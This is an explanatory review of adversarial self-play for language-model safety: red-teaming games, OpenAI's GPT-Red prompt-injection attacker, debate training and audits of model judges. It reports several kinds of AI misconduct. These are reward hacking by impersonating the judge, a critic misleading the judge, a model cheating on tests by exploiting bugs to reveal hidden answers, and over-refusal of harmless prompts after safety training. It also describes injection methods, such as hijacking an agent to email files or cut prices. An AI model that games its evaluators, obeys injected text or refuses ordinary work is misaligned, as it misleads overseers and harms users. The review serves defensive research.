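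Models trained with AdvGame or Self-RedTeam still need other defences. The GCG attack, which optimises strings that people may not be able to read, succeeded 25.3% of the time against the AdvGame version of Qwen and 23.4% of the time against the Self-RedTeam version.

### A generator against a safety classifier

Developers can train a separate classifier to flag harmful requests and answers, instead of training a chatbot to refuse. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier, DuoGuard. A generator rewrites labelled examples, often in another language, in ways meant to keep their labels correct, and its training favours rewrites that the classifier mislabels. The researchers then add the mislabelled rewrites to the classifier's training data and retrain the classifier from its original weights on the larger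 dataset.

In the idealised game, the best generator multiplies a text's original probability by $p^{-1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label and $\beta$ weights the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, a text that the classifier labels correctly with probability 0.1 gets nine times the boost of one with probability 0.9. Deng and colleagues prove that alternating updates converge to an equilibrium for a suitable $\beta$. The proof assumes that every rewrite still fits its original label. In practice, a generator could earn a reward by turning a harmful example into a harmless one that is still labelled "harmful", so the method includes filtering.

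Deng and colleagues report that a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters beat larger ones by about 10% on average in F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching more attacks and how much from fewer false alarms. If a developer uses the classifier to block content, its false alarms will cause it to refuse harmless text.

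### A partner that gives feedback

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce WaltzRL, which replaces the attacker with a cooperating agent. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent checks it for harm and over-refusal. If the feedback agent finds a problem, it suggests a change and the conversation agent revises the answer. Both agents start as Llama-3.1-8B and remain in use after training. The attacks come from the WildJailbreak dataset and don't adapt to the agents.

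The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't over-refuse, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change in that score. It earns +1 when its advice turns a harmful draft into an acceptable answer, and −1 when its advice spoils an acceptable draft. It gets this reward only if it also labelled the draft correctly. Without this condition, its judgments about when to step in became less accurate.

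The table shows average attack success across three sets of prompts and average over-refusal across two others, in percent. Llama Guard 4 is a separate classifier that replaces flagged answers with refusals.

| System | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without a feedback agent | 12.2 | 8.6 |
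| Two agents without training | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| WaltzRL, training only the feedback agent | 5.1 | 14.2 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Over-refusal fell by nearly as much when Zhang and colleagues trained the conversation agent alone. The reward and training prompts therefore seem to have mattered more than cooperation for reducing over-refusal. The feedback agent contributed more to safety, cutting attack success from 12.2% to 3.7%. Most of the drop in over-refusal was on OR-Bench, from 45.3% to 9.9%, and the training data included other prompts from that benchmark. On the other over-refusal test, the rate fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

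Running a second model adds cost and delay, though the feedback agent triggered a revision on only 6.7% of AlpacaEval's ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack now has to fool both agents. Their tests used fixed prompts and so don't show how hard that would be for an attacker who adapts to both.

On WildJailbreak, WaltzRL (Zhang et al.) reduced the attack success rate against a Llama model from 39.0% to 4.6%. For the same model, AdvGame (Paulus et al.) reduced it from 58.6% to 6.4%, and Self-RedTeam (Liu et al.) from 67.5% to 21.4%. The final rates can't rank the three methods because the untrained model's rate differed so much between the tests.

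## A production-scale attacker and defender run at OpenAI

OpenAI has run a much larger contest between attackers and defenders, focused on *prompt injection*. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will obey them. The danger is greatest for *agents*, which are models that use tools to browse the web, read email or edit files. For example, a web page could contain an instruction to upload the user's files to a stranger's server. This is an *indirect* injection because it arrives through a tool. In a *direct* injection, a user types instructions into the chat to override the developer's rules.

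OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned to write prompt injections by playing against a varied group of defenders, which trained at the same time. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. The training is self-play in the looser sense, since the attacker and defenders are separate models. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent, as it explained in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

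OpenAI says GPT-Red's training took as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs, and calls this unprecedented for work done purely for safety. The post doesn't give GPU-hours, so outsiders can't check the claim.

### One round of the game

OpenAI's researchers made most of the scenarios from ordinary training tasks, such as answering a question from search results or fixing a program. A round with an indirect injection works like this:

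1. The training system samples a task, and a defender starts working on it.
2. The system pauses when the defender is about to read something that a stranger could have written. It lets the attacker change one marked part, such as the body of an email or a region of a web page.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. It can repeat this many times before it submits a final version.
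4. The system rejects the final version if it breaks the scenario's restrictions. For example, an image that replaces a document must still contain the facts needed for the task.
5. The defender resumes work with the injection in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if its attack was valid and achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the injection and finished the original task.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a report, and the injection tells the defender to email the report to a stranger. Three of the possible outcomes are:

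| What the defender does | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the report and ignores the injection | Loses | Wins |
| Emails the report to the stranger | Wins | Loses |
| Refuses to open the report | Loses | Loses |

The last row means the game isn't zero-sum. As in AdvGame, both players can fail, and a defender that avoids all risk by doing nothing earns no reward. So the Self-RedTeam safety theorem doesn't apply. Many of the direct injections had symmetric rewards, though, in which one side's success counted as the other's failure.

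Prompt injection is also more practical for self-play than harmful requests, because code can often decide who won, for example by checking whether the defender revealed a secret number that the developer told it to protect. OpenAI's researchers also included some attempts to get harmful answers, and these needed a rubric for scoring how close each answer came to the worst possible one.

Attackers learned to exploit weaknesses even in the code. Some attacks were harmless requests that exposed an ambiguity in the developer's rules or in the program checking them. For example, a request for an answer in another language could count as a win for the attacker because the checker treated the foreign characters as forbidden symbols. Training a defender against such attacks teaches it about the checker but little about security. OpenAI says in an August addition to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)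 that it improved the grading in its direct tests to remove ambiguities and make the grader harder to exploit.

### Evidence that self-play helped

OpenAI's researchers also ran smaller experiments on direct injections, with a smaller model from the GPT-5 series as the defender. They compared three attackers:

- a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt;
- a frozen model that could also query the defender and revise;
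- an attacker that trained along with the defender.

The defender that faced the trained attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This agrees with the result of Paulus and colleagues' fixed-attacker control.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the tests resembled the training. For direct injections, OpenAI's researchers used six sets of attacks. Four came from trained attackers, a fifth mixed attacks from trained and frozen attackers, and only the sixth came from outside the company, from an online game in which people attacked one another's prompts. A defender that has practised against trained attackers should do well against their attacks in tests, even if it is no better against other kinds.

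The researchers next tested for cycling by saving attackers and defenders from different stages of training and playing them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every defender. If the attackers had been cycling, some of the later ones should have done worse against early defenders. The defenders' scores on the held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily, so there was no obvious sign that they were forgetting old defences. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others.

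In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using several defenders with different strengths encouraged it to search for each one's weaknesses. The researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight. Many failed, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

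Some of those failures could be a selection effect. Suppose every attack works half the time on every defender. If researchers collect the attacks that beat one defender and try each once on another, about half will fail, even though the attacker hasn't adapted to either defender. Repeated trials of each attack on its original target would separate selection from adaptation. The test also used frozen defenders, so it supports training against a varied group but isn't evidence for self-play as such.

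### GPT-Red against people and working agents

OpenAI then tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Part of that gap comes from being able to experiment on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it could not query the defender, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. OpenAI's researchers add that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that its strength is finding exactly which version of an attack works best.

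GPT-Red's skill also transferred to systems outside its training, including an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-Red got further on the harder ones. The researchers ran each attacker three times, so the difference is probably not due to chance, though ten scenarios is a small test.

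### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

After GPT-Red's training ended, OpenAI used it to generate injections and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. The results for GPT-5.6 therefore measure how useful GPT-Red's attacks are as training data. They are only indirect evidence about defenders that learn alongside an attacker, because GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's training.

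GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's main results are:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
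| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded against Sol |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The second row looks much worse than the others partly because OpenAI deliberately made that test hard. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left one dataset from each broad area and the whole domain of agentic coding out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, which is good evidence that it learned more than a list of known attacks. But on the hardest of these sets, it failed nearly half the time. Some of those failures may be grading errors, which OpenAI's researchers say can keep any model from a perfect score.

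The perfect result on human attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 against older models and couldn't revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

The imitation attacks make the defender treat text from someone else as its own earlier reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, which OpenAI presents as new. Researchers outside the company found it independently at about the same time, so self-play was not the only way to discover it.

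None of these comparisons isolates GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. The system card gives a longer series showing the share of known indirect injections each model resisted. *Connectors* are links to services such as email and calendars.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
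| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Almost all the progress on connectors came with GPT-5.2. OpenAI says it has used precursors of GPT-Red in every production model since GPT-5.3, which would mean something else caused that jump. But OpenAI has also said GPT-5.2 was the first model trained this way. The gain in search and function calling came later, so it fits the company's account better. OpenAI could isolate the effect by training the same model with and without GPT-Red's attacks.

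### Refusals and other behaviour

A model can resist injections by ignoring everything it reads, but that would make it a poor agent. For instance, if a user asks it to follow the installation steps in a file, it has to act on instructions that someone else wrote. OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, but the post gives no figures for either. The figures would matter because Llama stopped answering many harmless prompts after training with AdvGame.

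GPT-5.6's better resistance to injections did not extend to *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to get harmful help. In the system card's test, which spreads each attack over several turns, Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. The game rewarded mostly one kind of attack, and OpenAI's researchers say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks and attacks that use images, which may explain the result.

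Resisting injected instructions is also different from staying within what the user wants. According to the system card, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take unrequested actions in coding tasks, although the rate remained low. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Sol exploited bugs in the tests, for example to reveal hidden answers. METR did not test resistance to injections. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

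### The same attacker as teacher and examiner

GPT-Red wrote attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then tested the trained model. GPT-Red itself had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could revise individual attacks during the test, but it was not trained further to find GPT-5.6's new weaknesses. A low success rate therefore shows that GPT-5.6 can resist this attacker, but another attacker might still do much better.

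OpenAI published more detailed rates in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attempts succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are averages over test scenarios, not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. OpenAI also tested the models without the additional safeguards used in its products, so the same attacks would succeed less often in real use.

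However, an attacker can try more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a success rate of about 3.8% lets many attacks through over hundreds of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 32% in ten attempts and 98% in a hundred. The real figures are probably lower, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others may be nearly impossible.

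### Outside tests

Replication would require access to GPT-Red or enough detail to rebuild it. OpenAI keeps the model internal so that attackers can't use it, which is a reasonable precaution but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Yin, Jin and colleagues noted in *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) that neither the model nor the details of its training recipe were public.

In the most relevant outside test of GPT-5.6, researchers used their own small attacker model, which had trained against Luna and Terra. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, software development and daily life. The table compares their results with OpenAI's.

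| Test | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red in OpenAI's indirect test, per attempt | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Outside attacker on AgentDyn, per attempt | 18.3% | 69.6% |
| Outside attacker on AgentDyn, within ten attempts | 45.0% | 93.8% |

Luna had a slightly lower failure rate than Terra in OpenAI's test but a much higher one in the outside test. The two tests use different scenarios, and Yin and colleagues set the models to a medium level of reasoning, while OpenAI generally used a high one. Even so, the outside test is close to a test of exploitability because its attacker trained against the finished models, and its result for Luna was very different from GPT-Red's.

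Terra's rates also show why one shouldn't treat attempts as independent. If each attempt had an independent 18.3% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once in 87% of cases. The attacker succeeded in only 45%, because its successes were concentrated in the cases where Terra was weak.

The attacker had trained only on AgentDyn's software-development cases, but its skill transferred to the other two areas. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, the version trained against Terra beat Terra within ten attempts in 29.9% of cases, and a version trained only as far as Luna beat Luna in 72.5%. A standard fixed attack and the attacker model before training both scored zero against Luna and Terra on AgentDojo, so a developer who used only those two attacks would have concluded that both models were perfectly robust.

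Results for other models show how much a model's score depends on the attacker. When Yin and colleagues tried the Terra-trained attacker on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded within ten attempts in 35.5% of cases. After more training against Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded in 82.3%. It then succeeded against the newer Muse Spark 1.3 in 73.9% of cases without further training, even though Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to injections.

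Only one other outside benchmark covers earlier OpenAI models, and its results are mixed. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against GPT-5.4. That fits OpenAI's claim of steady improvement, but the small GPT-5-Nano had a lower rate than both, at 8.4%. Nano also completed fewer ordinary tasks than GPT-5, so it may have been less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

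OpenAI's figures continue to improve for newer models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays the company's October claim that GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the indirect test is the same as before, the failure rate has fallen from 3.77% to 2.87%. Yin and colleagues took the attacker that had trained against GPT-5.6 Terra and tested it on GPT-6-Luna, a cheaper model from the same generation as Sol. The attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases, compared with 21.8% against Google's Gemini-3.6-flash. The attacker may transfer more easily between OpenAI's models, so this doesn't show that Gemini is safer in general.

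Academic researchers are working on similar methods for the same problem. *CoDeL* (2026), for example, describes a defence that evolves together with the attacks. Open models would let other teams rerun the whole contest and then train a new attacker against the final defender.

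## Experiments in which a model decides who wins

Code could decide who won many of GPT-Red's games, but it can't judge whether an essay is well argued or advice is sound, so games that involve open-ended writing need a person or a model as referee. Writing down the requirements in advance helps only to a limited extent. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that free-form text has many requirements, often implicit, so checking them all takes a lot of work, and checking only a few gives an incomplete assessment.

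### What different judges return

SPPO uses PairRM, a pairwise preference model, as its judge, and Self-RedTeam used WildGuard, a classifier, to judge its games. Researchers also prompt general language models, including copies of the player, to act as judges.

| Judge | Signal it returns | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference model | The probability that one answer is better than another | Whether either answer is any good |
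| Classifier | A label, such as "harmful" or "refusal" | Differences between answers with the same label |
| Language model with a rubric | Points for each criterion that the answer meets | Anything missing from the rubric |
| The player itself | A score or verdict on its own answer | Mistakes that the player can't recognise |

In all four, the judge evaluates an answer using only what it notices itself. *Debate* adds a second model that argues against the answer, so the judge can also use what that model notices.

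### A debate about a hidden story

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater had to defend the correct answer, and the other had to defend the most tempting wrong answer. Both could read the story, which could be over 10,000 tokens long, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

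One question was why a family was travelling. Debater A argued that they were missionaries who wanted to colonise new planets, and quoted a relative's plan to build a community and have many children. Debater B argued that they wanted to make money, and quoted the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. The debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. Each then read both openings and wrote a second speech, and the judge picked a winner and gave its confidence.

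Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge after fine-tuning it on human verdicts, about a tenth of which were wrong. Before this fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B that had first been trained to imitate speeches by people and GPT-4 Turbo, so some distillation came before the self-play.

### From debates to preference pairs

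DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, but the two sides of a debate defend different answers. Arnesen and colleagues therefore made each debate branch:

1. They pick one debater at random as the target. It writes two versions of its opening speech, and its opponent writes one.
2. The debate continues separately from each version, and the target again writes two versions of its second speech.
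3. The judge reads the four resulting transcripts. A second speech's score is the judge's confidence in the target's side, and an opening's score is the average over the two transcripts that contain it.

Suppose one opening leads to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the other to 0.5 and 0.3. The openings' scores are the averages, 0.7 and 0.4. Ordinary DPO would treat the first opening as the certain winner. The modified loss instead trains the model towards a preference of $\sigma(7\times(0.7-0.4))\approx0.89$ for the first opening, and this target would be lower if the scores were closer.

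Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds. In the second round, they started again from the imitation model and trained it on the pairs from both rounds. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, although the researchers needed the answer key to set up each debate.

### Judge accuracy with and without an opponent

The trained debater beat the imitation model in 82.5% of debates. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters ($p < 10^{-6}$), a gain of about 17 of the 433 test questions. A single verdict per question for each model couldn't produce a p-value that small, so the comparison presumably draws on more debates. The p-value doesn't measure how much the gain would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

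For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained models for *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Training raised the share of verdicts in the consultant's favour from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. "Easier" questions are those for which the imitation-trained debater chose the correct side when free to choose.

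| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the debaters answer each other seems to add little, since two consultants who never see each other's speeches come within 2 points of debate. Verdicts were also just as accurate when each side gave only one speech.

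Having an opponent during training may matter more. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation model did. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was noisy. Nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so some of what the consultants learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained with.

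### When an opponent makes a judge more accurate

An opponent has a reason to bring up whatever the first speaker left out. In the story debate, a judge who heard only about the plan for a community would not know about the hundred million dollars. Tricks such as confident repetition may also matter less when both sides can use them. But much of the benefit of having an opponent depends on the judge lacking information. A judge that can read everything benefits only if the opponent notices something the judge would have missed.

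*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A model stronger than the judge proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Judges in these pairs mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

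In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can't establish a general rule. They did not train the debaters, so their experiment shows how useful a critic is before training has taught it to influence the judge.

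People may respond to debates differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while their accuracy stayed about the same with a single consultant. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, in which 57.6% would not be clearly better than guessing. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These debaters had no debate training either.

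### Training a solver against a critic

Google DeepMind researchers have since tested whether debate can train a model to give better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both Alice, who solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The problems have known answers, which the researchers used to measure progress but not to reward the players.

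When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets more reward by exploiting its judge's errors. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

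With Bob as a critic, the impersonation did not appear, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Her peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob (74.7%) than without him (72.6%). Training on the known answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

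Slower training could explain part of the result. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate for stability, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A run without Bob at the same slow pace would show how much of the delay in hacking came from having a critic.

Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs his critiques grew very long, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They also describe concurrent experiments by another team, on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

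Instructions that conflicted with the reward had little effect on Bob or Alice. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward when the judge rejected them, so he learned to nitpick instead. When Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore it and reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

A further experiment suggests that the judge limits how much a critic can help. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and used the answer key to train Bob. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a good critic is not enough if the judge doesn't use the critic's claims well.

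Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge, but they helped when the judge was very weak. To weaken it, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts then stayed most reliable when Alice could answer Bob's critique, even though both players had learned to bluster. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied in capital letters.

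### A quality score from a copy of the player

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game without debate in which one model wrote instructions as a Challenger and answered them as a Solver. A reward model acted as the judge and scored each answer. The Solver tried to raise the score, and the Challenger tried to lower it. In some runs, the game broke down. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code was clearly no help.

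Kuba and colleagues added a quality score, for which a frozen copy of the starting model gives one point for each of seven criteria met. Two criteria are about the instruction, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five are about the answer, such as whether it covers the core of the question. The quality score is added to both players' rewards, so the game is no longer zero-sum. For example, if two instructions both lead to answers that the reward model scores at 1, the Challenger would previously have earned −1 for each. If their quality scores are 6 and 2, it now earns 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the change rewards sensible instructions as well as difficult ones.

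The researchers report that with this addition, training could continue more or less indefinitely. Their published comparison is weaker evidence because it used a different, more reliable reward model. They measured how often GPT-4o judged each trained model's AlpacaEval answers better than those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model no better than the original would win about a third of the time, since ties count separately.

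| Starting point | Before self-play | Game reward only | With quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | About 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the quality score changed the number of wins by about four in the first row and 25 in the second. The comparison doesn't show whether the quality score would stop the Python habit under the old reward model, or whether replacing that reward model alone would have stopped it.

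The rubric may also have introduced a bias. Self-play lowered the win rate on Koala, a part of the benchmark made up of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues suspect this happened because the training instructions were too orderly, and the rubric gives a point for well-structured instructions.

### Frozen, retrained and co-trained judges

All the judges in these training runs stayed frozen during play. This makes rewards from different stages comparable, but it gives the players a fixed target, and they can exploit the same weakness in the judge on many questions. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, performance on new problems fell much more for a solver rewarded with the answer key than for one rewarded by the judge. They suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, while a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem.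 Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that judges without a reference answer can be vulnerable even when the policy isn't trained, if several answers are generated and the one the judge rates highest is kept.

In debate, the judge stays fixed but the critic can adapt. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that using a frozen critic worked no better than using none, and concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver.

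Retraining the judge can remove weaknesses that the players have found, as long as the new labels are reliable. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers generally became harder to fool after retraining, but they learned from problems with known answers. DuoGuard's classifier was retrained on rewritten examples that were supposed to keep their original labels. For essays or advice, people would have to supply new verdicts as the players' tactics changed. Arnesen and colleagues collected no such verdicts on their trained debaters' speeches, so their judge never learned from the tactics that self-play produced.

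A judge could also train alongside the players without new outside labels, but then nothing would tie its standards to the truth. If Kuba and colleagues had used the current model to give the quality score, the same update that changed the Solver's answers could have made the grader more lenient. Both could drift towards a shared standard that no person would accept, much as the negotiating models in Liao and colleagues' zero-sum game settled on a private way to record deals. None of these debate experiments included a judge trained this way, so the evidence for such drift is indirect.

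Drift in the judge would be hard to see from the reward alone, because a rising score could mean better answers or a more lenient judge. To tell them apart, researchers could test every version of the judge on the same held-out transcripts with known correct verdicts.

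## Audits of model judges against hidden correct answers

Researchers can use a hidden answer key to check whether a model trained to satisfy a judge is improving or just fooling the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in their debate experiments. The judge scores each answer without the key, and training uses only the judge's scores. The researchers then use the key to count how many of the accepted answers were right. The model and the judge can't adapt to the key because they never see it.

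### A model that trains on its own verdicts

Zhou ran an audit of this kind on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models that both wrote the answers and judged them. Each round had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model reads each answer, with the working shown, and accepts or rejects it.
3. When the model has accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training with the DPO loss favours the accepted one.

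If both answers in a pair are wrong, the model learns which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts. To make wrong answers common, Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning by turning off thinking mode and requiring the model to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. With these restrictions, Qwen3-4B answered 20.9% of the 1,319 test questions correctly.

Averaged over three training runs, the judge accepted 93.8% of the model's answers after two rounds, up from 71.6%, while accuracy was 20.2%. In a smaller test with 128 questions, acceptance stayed near 90% through five rounds and accuracy barely changed.

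The untrained model already accepted 71.6% of its answers, although only 20.9% were right. Training widened this gap from about 51 to 73.5 percentage points.

The gap widened because the answers changed, not because the judge became more lenient. Zhou showed a frozen copy of the original judge wrong answers from before and after a round of training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

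### The size of the gap

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts $a(1-r)$ of all answers correctly and $(1-a)f$ by mistake. Subtracting the accuracy from this total gives the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the truth:

$$a(1-r)+(1-a)f-a=(1-a)f-ar.$$

In one of Zhou's three runs, the trained model's judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.5% of right ones. At 20.2% accuracy, 798 of every thousand answers would be wrong, and the judge would accept 723 of them. It would reject 7 of the 202 right ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is therefore 716 answers in a thousand, or about 72 points, slightly below the three-run average.

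The gap can't exceed $1-a$, because a judge can't accept more than all of the wrong answers. A model that is usually right leaves little room for a gap, however bad its judge is. Zhou's results show this when the limit is calculated from the accuracy before training:

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
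| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

The gap on TruthfulQA is negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. A small gap doesn't prove that a judge is good. The judge in the third row accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but its gap is small because there were few of them. Someone who relies on a judge to catch rare errors should look at the share of wrong answers it accepts.

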